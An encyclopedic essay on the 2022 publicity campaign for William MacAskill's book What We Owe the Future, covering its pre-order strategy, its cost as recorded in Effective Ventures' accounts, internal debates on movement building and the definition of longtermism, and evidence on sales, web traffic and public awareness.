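# The launch of What We Owe the Future and the debate over publicity as movement building

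## How the campaign was built and what it cost

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford. In it he defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022, after a publicity campaign on a scale few philosophy books receive. MacAskill's own research organisation ran the campaign, partly with charitable money, and hoped it would attract new supporters to a movement as well as readers. Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's leading donors, went bankrupt.

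The movement is effective altruism, whose members try to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with given resources. The name also covers the research behind the movement. Fortune (2025) credits its founding to MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, and describes it as encouraging donors to use data and reason. Movement building is work meant to increase the number, commitment or influence of people acting on a set of ideas. It is usually called field-building when the aim is to build a profession or a research field. Popular books were already part of movement building in effective altruism. MacAskill had written *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism, and Ord had written *The Precipice*, on risks to humanity's survival.

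The Forethought Foundation, MacAskill's research organisation, ran the book campaign. Legally, it was a project of Effective Ventures, a charity group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge donations. The British charity in the group was itself called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 17 August 2022, the day after the book's American publication, which makes older documents confusing. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

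### The argument of the book

MacAskill's argument has three premises. Future people count morally as much as people alive now. There could be very many of them, because humanity may last a very long time and more people may be alive at any one moment than today. Their lives could go very well or very badly, depending in part on what people do now.

Most of the book defends the last premise, that we can improve the long-term future, which MacAskill expected readers to find hardest to believe. Answering readers' questions after the launch, he said that his main aim in chapters two to seven was to answer someone who thinks this idea is crazy. He argues that we can avert permanent catastrophes, so that civilisation survives and there is more future life, or change civilisation's trajectory, so that future life goes better. To support the second route, he argues that the abolition of slavery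 may not have been inevitable, and that if history ran again the dominant values might be very different. He also warns of "value lock-in", an event after which a single value system persists for an extremely long time, and thinks that artificial general intelligence could bring one about. He treats engineered pathogens and misaligned AI as the gravest extinction threats. He considers civilisation fairly likely to recover from a collapse, and he worries that technological stagnation could last for hundreds or thousands of years.

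How bad extinction would be depends on whether it is good for happy people to come into existence. MacAskill thinks it is, provided their lives are good enough, and he expects the future to be positive on balance. A reader who rejects the view that creating happy people is good has much less reason to prevent extinction, but still has reason to improve the future's trajectory, since that affects people who will exist anyway.

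The book defends longtermism in what MacAskill called its "weak" form. Strong longtermism makes the more demanding claim that long-run outcomes matter most when we choose what to do. MacAskill does not rank the actions he recommends. He said that doing so would have taken several more books, including one on the risk from AI alone, and that the rankings would have gone out of date. For individuals, he puts career choice first and rates donations well above changes in personal consumption.

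### From pre-orders to publication

The campaign began in March and April 2022, when MacAskill and Abie Rohrig, who had joined the team to run publicity after the book was written, asked members of the effective altruism community to preorder it four or five months before its release. MacAskill told them that preordering was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. He wanted the book to be an "*Animal Liberation* for future generations", after Peter Singer's book on the treatment of animals, and hoped it would reach philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers.

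The campaign sought pre-orders because bestseller lists count them as first-week sales, so months of orders count in a single week. Booksellers also use early orders to decide how many copies to stock and how prominently to display them. MacAskill feared that Amazon and Barnes & Noble would see his book as "just another philosophy book", buy few copies and run out. That had happened to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, after Elon Musk tweeted about it. A place on the *New York Times* list would then attract buyers who follow such lists and journalists who would otherwise have no reason to get in touch.

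The team cited a 2004 study which found that an appearance on the *New York Times* bestseller list raised sales by 57% for first-time authors and by 13 or 14% on average over a book's first year. MacAskill was not a first-time author, so the more modest average is the better guide. The team had no estimate of the effect on press coverage, which mattered more because the campaign's stated purpose was to get journalists and other influential people talking about longtermism.

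The advice to supporters followed from how the lists work:

- **Format.** Buy the hardcover if you have no preference. The *New York Times* keeps a separate hardcover list that gets more attention for new books, while e-books count only towards a combined list with more competitors. (The team at first pointed to an e-book list that no longer existed, and corrected itself when a reader noticed.)
- **Quantity.** Rohrig called "organic" sales critical before launch, meaning orders of 20 or fewer copies from individual accounts, without giveaways or reimbursement. Large giveaways, like those already running for *The Precipice*, could wait until the book was out.
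- **Timing.** People whose followers were mostly effective altruists should share the link at once. Those with a general audience should hold off until nearer publication, because few people buy a book so far ahead.

The campaign also considered small incentives for readers. MacAskill offered video calls to eight people drawn at random from those who sent in a receipt, and Rohrig's team considered handing out bookmarks with QR codes at the movement's conferences. Some members objected to the book's price, about $30 on Amazon in the United States. The team replied that the publisher had set the price and that bookshops might later discount it by perhaps 25%.

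Rohrig also asked members which shows, websites and public figures to approach, especially to reach young people who might switch careers. They suggested climate podcasts, the *Guardian*, Instagram, self-improvement newsletters and *The Tim Ferriss Show*, where 80,000 Hours had already advertised. When one person urged the team to be sophisticated about discounts and bestseller lists, another replied that it was important to stay above board and that bestseller status was not worth risking the movement's reputation. The first person agreed, and then suggested a website that would refund buyers for up to ten copies. The exchange shows that the organisers could see how close their method was to an improper one. Authors commonly ask sympathisers to buy one real copy early, but if the campaign had paid for the copies, sales would have reflected its budget rather than demand.

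Rohrig set the start of the pre-order drive to the general public for mid-June, eight weeks before publication. A public web page repeated the case for ordering early, with the same prize of a call with MacAskill. *The Bookseller*, the British trade magazine, ran an interview on 15 July. Then, in under two weeks, came most of the coverage that people remember:

| Date in August 2022 | Outlet | Form |
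|---|---|---|
| 5 | *The New York Times* | essay by MacAskill |
| 8 | *The New Yorker* | profile |
| 9 | *The Ezra Klein Show* | podcast interview |
| 10 | *Time* | cover story on the movement and the book |
| 11 | *Foreign Affairs* | essay by MacAskill |
| 16 | NPR | feature on publication day |

The BBC carried another essay by MacAskill in the same weeks, and he appeared on *The Daily Show*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast and with the podcaster Ali Abdaal. Nearly everything in the table came out before the book did, so any sales it prompted would still count towards the first week. MacAskill set out the argument himself in three of the prominent pieces, those in *The New York Times*, *Foreign Affairs* and the BBC, which gave him control over the wording that a profile or review does not allow. It is unclear how many of these appearances the hired publicists arranged and how many came from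 editors' own interest.

On launch day, MacAskill put different shop links in different media, because spreading sales across booksellers helps with bestseller rankings, and asked supporters for honest reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. One supporter reported the book at number 52 on Amazon's bestseller list. It later made the *New York Times* list, the target MacAskill had named in the spring. Oneworld published the British edition on 1 September with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. Swedish, Dutch and Korean editions were already on the way.

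### Preparing the movement for attention

While Rohrig's team sold the book, communications staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Forethought Foundation and Open Philanthropy prepared for the attention it might bring. Before publication, they told members to expect more coverage, some enthusiastic and some hostile, as the movement's money and ideas spread and the book came out.

For several years before the campaign, most effective altruist organisations had sought little or no press, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice on journalists had been mainly cautionary. The staff still thought caution sensible for any single organisation, since media work is worth doing only if done well and few projects prioritised it. But together, those choices had left the public with a confused picture of the movement, and the staff wanted people to agree or disagree with an accurate one.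 Writers in the movement use the term "fidelity" for how accurately an idea survives as it passes from its originators through media to new audiences.

Several organisations hired a communications firm to help them work out which audiences they most wanted to reach, what those audiences already thought, and which ideas to present first. Staff also collected success stories from effective altruist projects to offer to journalists. Their advisers recommended never repeating a misconception, even to deny it. An organisation would explain its own view and leave most hostile articles unanswered. Members were not to approach celebrities or very rich people on their own, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was already approaching them in a coordinated way.

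A journalist who read the plan endorsed much of it. The journalist conceded that staying quiet had perhaps helped keep the movement out of the news, but thought it mattered just as much that few reporters had yet had a reason to look into it. The journalist said more reporters would do so now, partly because the movement had good stories to tell and partly because the press has a civic duty to cover concentrations of power and money.

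### What the campaign cost

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) gives the firmest figure for the cost, listing £1,660,504 for marketing among Forethought's direct costs. That was 42% of Forethought's spending that year and nearly two-thirds of the direct marketing costs of the whole group, which included 80,000 Hours and its own advertising. A member of the movement who went through the accounts reported the sum on the movement's discussion forum as £1.6 million for marketing *What We Owe the Future*.

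That reading is probably close, but the figure covers all of Forethought's marketing in Britain and America, and the charity did not break it down by book or type of expense. The best reason to attribute most of the spending to the book is that Effective Ventures listed "finalising, publishing and marketing" it among Forethought's objectives for the year and named no other product that would need advertising on this scale.

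The larger difficulty is that the accounting year closed on 30 June 2022, nearly seven weeks before the American publication. The charity books a cost once it has an obligation to pay, so the figure may include some launch work agreed in advance. But it cannot include anything the team decided to spend in July, August and September, when spending on this kind of campaign is usually heavy.

The next year's accounts, in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), give Forethought's total spending but no separate figure for marketing the book. The total of £1,733,458 covered salaries, research and grants, as well as promotion of the paperback and of new translations in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland. The accounts also exclude the American sister charity, which separated from the British one in December 2022. In the previous financial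 year, the American charity had accounted for about half of Forethought's spending, including some of the book's marketing.

Effective Ventures also recorded £119,614 in royalties from the book as income, about 7% of the previous year's marketing spending. The campaign would have been a commercial failure, but nobody had proposed it as a way to make money.

A much larger number, $10 million, comes from Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism. In one article, Torres wrote of a promotional budget of roughly that size. In another, more detailed article, Torres made a weaker claim, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge who said that MacAskill had hired several PR firms, one of them at $12,000 a month, and that his team had "floated" a budget ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to support from Moskovitz. That account does not establish that the team budgeted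 or spent $10 million.

Members of the movement doubted Torres's figure of $10 million, asking how Torres could know it and whether it included the publisher's own promotion. One calculated that spending that much on publicity firms at $12,000 a month each would take nearly 140 firms working for six months. The arithmetic is correct, but it is weak evidence against the figure because retainers are only one part of a publicity budget. Forethought's recorded marketing spending must also have gone largely to other things, unless it employed a great many publicists.

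The accounts are a better test of the $10 million figure. If everything the British charity spent on Forethought in the launch year went on the book, that spending and the earlier marketing line add up to £3.4 million, or somewhat over $4 million. If the American charity also spent as much on Forethought that year as it had the year before, and all of it went on the book, the total is about $7 million. Actual spending of $10 million by Forethought therefore looks unlikely, but the accounts are consistent with a $10 million spending limit that was discussed and never approached. These totals exclude whatever Basic Books and Oneworld spent.

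The campaign's funders are harder to identify than its cost. Forethought's restricted fund began the 2021–22 year with £769,374, received £1,103,053, and finished £2,077,067 in deficit. Effective Ventures said that a grant agreed after the year's end had covered the shortfall, but did not name the donor. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate because it gave the British charity £38.3 million that year, roughly two-thirds of the charity's income, though no source shows that it made this grant. The FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm, gave the British charity £1,478,708 in the same year, but the accounts do not connect that money with the book.

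Open Philanthropy did pay for some activities around the book, on a far smaller scale. It granted $37,128 to the British charity and $75,617 to the American one, both to reimburse student organisers who bought copies for reading groups and club events. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* dates the American grant to March 2023, seven months after publication, and the funder made both grants at the same time. Unless the money repaid groups for copies they already had, the grants did not add to first-week sales. Open Philanthropy gave a further $80,500 to Michael West for an essay contest on the book, to cover prizes, marketing, copies and judges' fees. It classed all three grants as work to enlarge the community of people concerned with global catastrophic risks, which is movement building.

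## The arguments for and against a large publicity campaign

### The case for spending on a book

Newspapers and talk shows seldom cover an idea just because somebody thinks it important, but a new book gives them an occasion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, recalls an academic telling him that writing a book is "an excuse to have a public relations campaign". A publicist can offer the author to programmes as a guest and to journalists as news. Few people need to read the book, because most of the public will see only a paragraph or so. Alexander thought the campaign for *What We Owe the Future* had plainly worked by that standard. He had pre-ordered his own copy in March at the request of the movement's leaders.

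That explains why a movement might want a book, but not why it should pay heavily to promote one. The Centre for Effective Altruism had considered this question in 2015, when it was promoting Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Book sales roughly follow a power law, in which most books sell few copies and a few sell enormous numbers. The Centre's outreach team estimated that the median professionally published book probably sells fewer than 1,000 copies, while the biggest sellers sell thousands of times as many. These bestsellers pull the average far above the median. From the authors' advances, the team guessed that publishers expected average lifetime sales of about 20,000 copies for Singer's book and 60,000 for MacAskill's, but it warned that each would most likely sell far fewer. It promoted them for the small chance of selling hundreds of thousands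 of copies, or even millions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a book has a 1% chance of selling a million copies and otherwise sells 10,000. A campaign would cost $1 million, and every 1,000 copies sold bring one lasting recruit to the movement. The table compares a campaign that raises the chance of selling a million copies to 3% with one that raises it only to 1.1%.

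| Hypothetical case | No campaign | Chance rises to 3% | Chance rises to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | 19,900 | 39,700 | 20,890 |
| Extra copies | – | 19,800 | 990 |
| Cost per extra copy | – | about $51 | about $1,010 |
| Cost per lasting recruit | – | about $51,000 | about $1 million |

Both campaigns face the same lopsided market, so the skew does not justify the spending by itself. The argument depends on the assumption that money can noticeably raise the chance of a runaway success. (The recruitment rate matters too. Halve it and each recruit costs twice as much.)

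The Centre's own analysis gave some reason to doubt that assumption. It used a toy model in which marketing determines each book's first few sales, and every later buyer copies an earlier buyer picked at random. Doubling a book's initial share of sales doubles its final share on average, so marketing helps only in proportion to the early share it produces. Quality has a larger effect, because a book that readers are more likely to recommend gains share in every round. Bad luck in the early rounds can still cause a heavily marketed book or a good one to fail.

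Nor could anyone learn much from the result of one campaign. In the example, even the better campaign fails 97 times in 100, and when the book does sell a million copies, there is a one-in-three chance that it would have done so anyway. The Centre's team had a real example in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's team had sent out dozens of copies, including one to Musk, before Musk's tweet drove up sales, and nobody could tell whether the free copy had led to the tweet. A forum member later raised the same problem with *What We Owe the Future*, asking how anyone could be confident enough of the effect to spend millions, particularly since the member thought *The Precipice* was the better book. The member was still promoting MacAskill's book and thought the campaign was much more likely to help than to harm.

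Alexander instead questioned whether the public needed longtermism. He cited a then-current forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 who accepts that forecast has a selfish reason to worry about misaligned AI, without any theory about people in the year 30,000. The same goes for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander reasoned that MacAskill must think longtermism sometimes changes what people should do, since he promoted it to the public, but Alexander could not tell from the book when it does.

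In a reply included in a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim argued that governments and companies treat even 30 years as too far away to plan for, so anything that lengthens their view helps. He thought pandemic prevention and AI safety would deserve more money even if we discounted the future by 2% a year. This is a good reason to promote longer planning horizons but a weaker one to promote longtermism, because someone who discounts at that rate gives almost no weight to the distant generations on whom MacAskill's argument depends.

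### Doubts inside the movement

Effective altruists had worried for years about what publicity does to complicated ideas. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Kerry Vaughan (2017) described the thinking at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vaughan compared the spread of an idea to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from player to player. With effective altruism, the greater danger is that each retelling strips out context, rather than that people mishear. Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether its setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. A long private conversation does well by these criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails all four.

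Vaughan's cautionary example was earning to give, the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate more. MacAskill had defended it in a 15-page philosophy paper. When he and others gave the press a simpler version, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre therefore moved away from mass media and towards conferences, local groups, academic work, books and podcasts.

Since Vaughan approved of books and podcasts, the fidelity model is not a straightforward argument against MacAskill's campaign, which used both. But a book launch also produces headlines, profiles and short clips, which reach many people who never open the book.

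The best reply to Vaughan is that when an organisation stays out of a noisy channel, other people describe its ideas there instead, usually less accurately. A campaigner who had advised politicians on social media makes this argument in *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*. The campaigner remained sympathetic to Vaughan's caution about mass media, but the reasoning also applies to any movement that journalists will write about anyway. Vaughan later added that some misunderstandings do much less harm than others, and that appeals to give effectively seemed fairly safe to spread. Longtermism is probably less safe because it is further from what most people already believe.

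Vaughan drew on an earlier model from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which also appears in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*. Cotton-Barratt places each person on two scales, awareness (how much they know about the movement) and inclination (how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more). Publicity raises awareness across the population, while advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their inclination.

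Whether publicity or advocacy works better depends on where the movement is heading. If it has a natural maximum size, or if nearly everyone who learns about it will come to accept it, publicity is usually better because it helps the movement reach that point sooner. If the movement will remain controversial, advocacy usually matters more because people's opinions can change its final size. A movement can also collapse if opinion turns against it.

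Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a controversial movement that has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and is heading for a million. Some provocative publicity would bring in 300 people, putting growth a month ahead of schedule, but would put off 1% of those who might ever join. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's current size, but 10,000 at full size. Reaching full size a month early would add roughly 80,000 person-years of membership, while going without 10,000 members for 20 years would lose 200,000. The publicity would therefore be a net loss, unless people forgot the controversy within about eight years of the movement reaching full size.

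Assuming the movement had about 3,000 people, he also valued one new member at perhaps $300,000 of future work and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion at perhaps $150,000. He admitted that he had more or less made these numbers up, though he would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. By these estimates, publicity could easily do net harm. The better campaign in the hypothetical example gains about 20 members, but putting off 40 more people than it won over would cancel that benefit.

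Cotton-Barratt's model is compatible with a book campaign. MacAskill's essays are closer to Cotton-Barratt's example of advocacy, a persuasive newspaper opinion piece, than to his example of publicity, a widely reported stunt. Cotton-Barratt also advised winning over good communicators early. Other parts of his article count against the campaign. In a foreword added in 2017, he noted that large movements are hard to coordinate, so some causes may need only a small community of well-placed people. He also thought a shortage of credible work on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, was holding back interest in them. Doing that work might therefore win more support than talking about the risks.

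Both models assume that the movement has an agreed message to spread. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a review for *Asterisk* magazine also titled *What We Owe The Future*, doubted that the book contained such a message. She agreed with 99% of the worldview but called MacAskill's views "eccentric" within his own movement. Her main example was AI. In a footnote, he puts the chance that humans lose control of the future to AI systems this century at around 3%, and most longtermists put it substantially higher. They fear that developers will fail to give powerful systems the goals they intend, while MacAskill thinks developers are more likely to succeed and to build in the narrow values of the twenty-first century. If he is right, improving today's values is crucial, but if the others are right, the urgent task is ensuring that humanity has a future at all. Piper also found his practical advice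 thin, and reported that the general public had liked the book more than the movement did.

In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), agreed that MacAskill underestimated the risk of an AI takeover. He added that MacAskill overestimated the risk from stagnation and did not make his priorities clear. Lifland also warned that people who joined because of the book might feel "bait-and-switched" when they spoke to 80,000 Hours or visited a student group and found that most people there considered AI the biggest longtermist priority. Vaughan had worried that journalists would distort the message, but in this case the distortion would come from MacAskill himself.

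One answer is that MacAskill was entitled to argue for his own views, but Piper's point was that the book presented itself as an introduction to longtermism, and newcomers would not know which parts were only his. When he announced the book, MacAskill also responded to a related complaint that the movement should simply tell people catastrophe may be near. He replied that promoting concern for future generations was consistent with saying so.

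Another critic on the forum thought the book was confused about AI risk and said it had given many people a mistaken impression of the movement by describing a methodology that basically no longtermist follows. The critic still considered the marketing reasonable, because an author who believed the book was important would sensibly spend a substantial amount on it. That is a fair defence of MacAskill's decision but a weaker one of the donors who paid, since they could have asked whether other longtermists shared his opinion of the book.

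### The dispute over the definition

Critics outside the movement suspected that the campaign was misleading. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, argued that it promoted a mild version of a view that its leaders held in a stronger form. The main evidence was a forum post, *'Longtermism'*, in which MacAskill (2019) proposed using "longtermism" for the milder view and "strong longtermism" for the more demanding one, which he had originally called "longtermism".

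Torres is right about the central point. MacAskill's first reason for the change was that the milder idea appeals to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, while even supporters of the stronger idea find it unintuitive. He added that the movement would achieve most of what it wanted if the public accepted the milder idea and acted on it. In Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), an interview released two days before Torres's article, he still called the stronger idea more likely than not to be true.

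The suggestion that MacAskill hid this is much weaker, since he was saying it on a podcast in the middle of the campaign. He had also defined both versions publicly and written a paper on the stronger one with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In 2019 he gave other reasons for preferring the weaker one, which Torres leaves out. He said that environmentalists and feminists claim only that their causes are important, and that the philosophies he could think of that claimed to outrank everything else, such as totalitarian Marxism and fascism, were not ones he wanted to emulate. Some effective altruists wanted the definition weaker still. Cotton-Barratt commented that honesty might make him hesitate to endorse longtermism as MacAskill had drafted it, with future people mattering just as much as people today. The definition MacAskill settled on for the book in 2021 does not include that clause.

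He was partly guessing about what the public would accept. He and Aron Vallinder had surveyed Americans with university degrees and found broad support for giving distant generations the same moral weight as the present one. David Moss replied that few respondents like to say that some people matter less, which inflates agreement, and that his own survey had produced quite different results.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2022, MacAskill gave two more reasons for defending only the milder view. The first was that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations and he would be very happy with 1%, so the choice between the two versions makes no practical difference for now. The second was that he was far more confident of the milder one, and "less happy to stand up in public and defend" the stronger. Torres might take that remark as an admission about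 public relations, but MacAskill presented it as uncertainty, and someone who thinks a view is only somewhat more likely to be true than false has an honest reason not to campaign for it. He told Clearer Thinking that he could change his mind if nobody can predictably affect the distant future, if civilisation can never eliminate some small yearly risk of extinction, or if ethics is not about increasing the impartial good.

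A commenter called ishaan raised a more persuasive version of the worry under the 2019 post, warning of motte-and-bailey arguments, in which people advance an ambitious claim and retreat to an easily defended one when challenged. Longtermists might answer doubts about a particular project by saying that future people matter, which the doubter never denied. Even insiders could lose track of who held which view. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* criticized strong longtermism and named Ord and MacAskill as typical proponents, and its author later added notes pointing to their replies. But the author also thought that ordinary longtermism already calls for overwhelmingly more work on existential risk, which supports MacAskill's claim that the difference between the two versions matters little in practice.

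It is harder to tell whether MacAskill said little about digital minds in the book to protect its image. Some longtermists think that conscious beings running on computers could one day vastly outnumber biological people, and MacAskill and Greaves had written that the Milky Way might hold about 10<sup>45</sup> of them. According to Torres, the book mentions digital minds only as possible replacements for human workers. MacAskill told a Reddit user who asked about the subject that he thought it was really important but had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill had feared the subject would sound too strange.

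Torres had no direct evidence of that motive, and MacAskill's reply linked to a paper on digital minds, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide the topic. Still, an author short of space has to choose what to cut, and readers' likely reaction may have influenced the choice. A commenter on Lifland's post thought that if digital minds are essential to how leading longtermists see the future, the movement should discuss them in public even if the topic puts people off.

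Torres also quoted Cotton-Barratt's advice to conform to social norms and avoid needless controversy as a sign of how calculating the movement was about its image. In the same article, Cotton-Barratt had warned against dropping unpopular ideas to help the movement grow, because the resulting movement might not be worth spreading.

### The *New Yorker* profile

The people running a publicity campaign can choose their own definitions but can't control what journalists write. Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill, "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", came out in *The New Yorker* eight days before the book. Members of the movement mostly admired it. One called it neither hagiographic nor a hit piece. Another thought it an exemplary profile and said the movement was now powerful enough to justify public scrutiny, but complained of gossip, false balance and needless intrusions on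 privacy. A third worried that its emphasis on personal sacrifice might provoke people who dislike conspicuous do-gooders. A fourth thought it was probably closer to the best case than the worst, given how much research Lewis-Kraus had done, but was still a bit anxious about whether the movement's arguments would hold up under wider attention.

Even a well-researched profile left one reader with an objection. The reader told Astral Codex Ten that longtermists have no way of finding out when their work has gone wrong, whereas people who distribute bed nets can spot mistakes within a couple of years. Alexander answered that cancer researchers get poor feedback too, and nobody thinks they should stop.

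The campaign's defenders and critics disagree on two factual questions: whether the publicity brought in people who stayed, and whether it made a later scandal, such as the collapse of FTX that November, more damaging. The expected-value argument depends on recruits staying, but if Lifland was right about the bait-and-switch, many would leave once they discovered what other longtermists thought. More people notice when a donor to a better-known movement is disgraced, though some of them may already have heard a fair account of what the movement stands for.

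## What the campaign achieved

### Copies sold

*What We Owe the Future* reached number seven on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list. A dagger beside the title meant that some shops had reported bulk orders, and members of the movement asked how much of the ranking came from purchases by organisations close to MacAskill. Someone on his team replied that MacAskill was holding a couple of events with large purchases for attendees, and that several university groups had placed large orders early in the summer for their autumn reading groups. The team had been pushing early sales so that Basic Books would print enough copies. The publisher had planned the small first run typical of a philosophy book, and a reprint can take more than a month. The team member said that these purchases made up a minority of sales, and someone else in the movement asked whether that meant just under half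 or closer to 1%.

The explanation about the print run is believable, since *Superintelligence* had run short in the same way. But in the spring Rohrig had asked for small individual orders before the launch and said large giveaways could wait, so the groups' orders went against that advice. If those orders included the copies Open Philanthropy later paid for, the movement's own donors helped put the book on the list. Some individual buyers were also members answering the appeal for pre-orders. The ranking is better evidence that the movement could organise its supporters than that the general public wanted the book.

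The working figure for total sales is 100,000 copies worldwide, from Scott Alexander's *Contra Stone On EA*. Alexander was replying to Lyman Stone, a critic who had looked for the movement's influence in the charitable giving of whole cities, and he mentioned the book in passing to show how few people effective altruism had reached. He called it the most popular book on the subject and said it had sold "only 100,000 copies", but didn't say where the number came from or whether it included e-books, audiobooks and giveaways. Effective Ventures reported that the book had "sold well", without giving a number. In *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future*, a member of the movement asked on its forum how many copies had sold or, failing that, how anyone might estimate the number.

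If Alexander's figure is roughly right, the book did very well by ordinary standards. It beat the 60,000 or so that the Centre for Effective Altruism thought MacAskill's previous publisher had expected from *Doing Good Better*. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* sold about 45,000 copies in its first ten years. It was not the runaway success, with sales in the high hundreds of thousands or the millions, that would most easily justify a large promotional budget. Singer's book also suggests a cheaper route to readers: when his organisation gave away a tenth-anniversary edition, it distributed about as many copies in six months as the original had sold in a decade. (People may be less likely to finish a book they got for nothing.)

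Effective Ventures recorded £1,660,504 for Forethought's marketing, which is £16.60 a copy for 100,000 copies, or roughly 70% of the American cover price. Royalties returned about £1.20 a copy. The true cost was probably higher, because the recorded amount leaves out later spending by the team and everything the publishers spent. If all of the British charity's spending on Forethought in the following year also went on the book, the cost rises to about £34 a copy.

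A donor deciding whether to fund a campaign would also want to know the cost of each *extra* copy sold. MacAskill already had a committed readership and would have sold some books without Forethought's help. If half the copies would have sold anyway, the cost of £16.60 per copy becomes £33.20 per extra copy. Nobody can say what the fraction is, because there was no second launch without the campaign for comparison.

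### Attention

The campaign also aimed to get people talking about longtermism, and it plainly did. Besides the coverage in the weeks around publication, Astral Codex Ten listed features in *Vox*, *The Atlantic*, *Wired* and *Boston Review*, interviews with Sam Harris, Tyler Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel, and tweets by Elon Musk and the politician Andrew Yang. Tim Ferriss also interviewed MacAskill on his show, which members had suggested in the spring.

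It is harder to tell how many people the coverage brought to the movement. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), an analysis posted on the movement's forum, used the Centre for Effective Altruism's public data to track traffic to effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main introductory website. From April 2017 to July 2022, the homepage drew between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month. In October 2022 it drew about 50,000, which the analyst attributed to the book's publicity. The increase was large for the site but small compared with the audience of a *Time* cover or *The Daily Show*. Even if August and September were as busy as October, the three months would have brought only 90,000 to 120,000 more views than usual, and one person can account for several views.

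Google searches for "effective altruism" rose noticeably around the book's release, then quickly fell back to the upper end of their earlier range, but visits to the homepage did not fall with them. If press coverage alone had been driving those visits, the two would probably have fallen together. Links from podcasts, newsletters or advertisements could have brought in visitors who had not searched for the movement by name, but this is a guess. The analyst inferred the cause of the October figure from its timing and had no data on where the visitors came from.

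Traffic to the site's introductory page is probably a better sign of interest, because people go there when they want an explanation. It was lower in June 2022 than in February. It may have been in a long decline that the launch interrupted for a few months, but a configuration error spoiled the data for March to May, so the trend is uncertain. If so, the campaign would have had a real but temporary benefit, bringing in a burst of curious people when fewer were arriving by other routes.

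The movement's newsletter list, a possible measure of whether visitors wanted to hear more, grew by an average of 289 people a month between June 2020 and the start of November 2022. The launch took up fewer than three of those 29 months, so the average does not show how many people subscribed because of the book. For comparison with the homepage figures, even if subscriptions had doubled throughout the launch, fewer than 1,000 extra people would have joined the list.

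### Public awareness

Polls can test whether the publicity left a lasting impression on the wider public, but people readily say they have heard of things they haven't. In 2023 the pollster YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, thought that figure exceptionally unlikely, because its own surveys had produced similar numbers until it checked the answers.

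Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 American adults in April 2022, after the appeal for pre-orders had begun but before the press coverage. Respondents first picked the terms they knew from a list that included effective altruism and 19 unrelated items, to avoid hinting at the survey's subject. Those who picked effective altruism rated their understanding of it, explained it in their own words and said where they had come across it. Researchers then sorted the explanations by hand. An explanation met the "stringent" standard if someone unfamiliar with the idea was very unlikely to have given it, for instance if it described using evidence to do the most good with one's donations or career. Vaguer explanations that probably showed some familiarity met the "permissive" standard. The researchers also excluded anyone who claimed to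 know of people with made-up names.

About 19% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 6.7% met the permissive standard and 2.6% the stringent one. Even the lowest figure is probably too high, because people can work out a fair definition from the two words and some respondents seem to have looked the term up. Among those who met the stringent standard, 10.4% also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term on the list, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample.

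Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise after the launch:

| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the looser check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | about 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

The later figures do not show that the public forgot about effective altruism after the launch, because the survey's methods changed. By 2024 the researchers were rejecting definitions that people had copied or lightly reworded from the internet, and they asked for an explanation only from people who claimed at least a basic understanding. Both changes lower the later figures, but a respondent who mentioned a scandal involving the movement now counted as having heard of it, which raises them. The first column is unaffected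 by the changes in marking, and it shows no sign of growth either. Rethink Priorities concluded only that there had been no dramatic increase by October 2023, and cautioned that small changes are hard to measure when so few people know the term.

In a 2025 Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 people, 5% claimed to know the word "longtermism", while 8% claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented. Respondents were about as likely to say they recognized MacAskill's name as that of a fictitious person.

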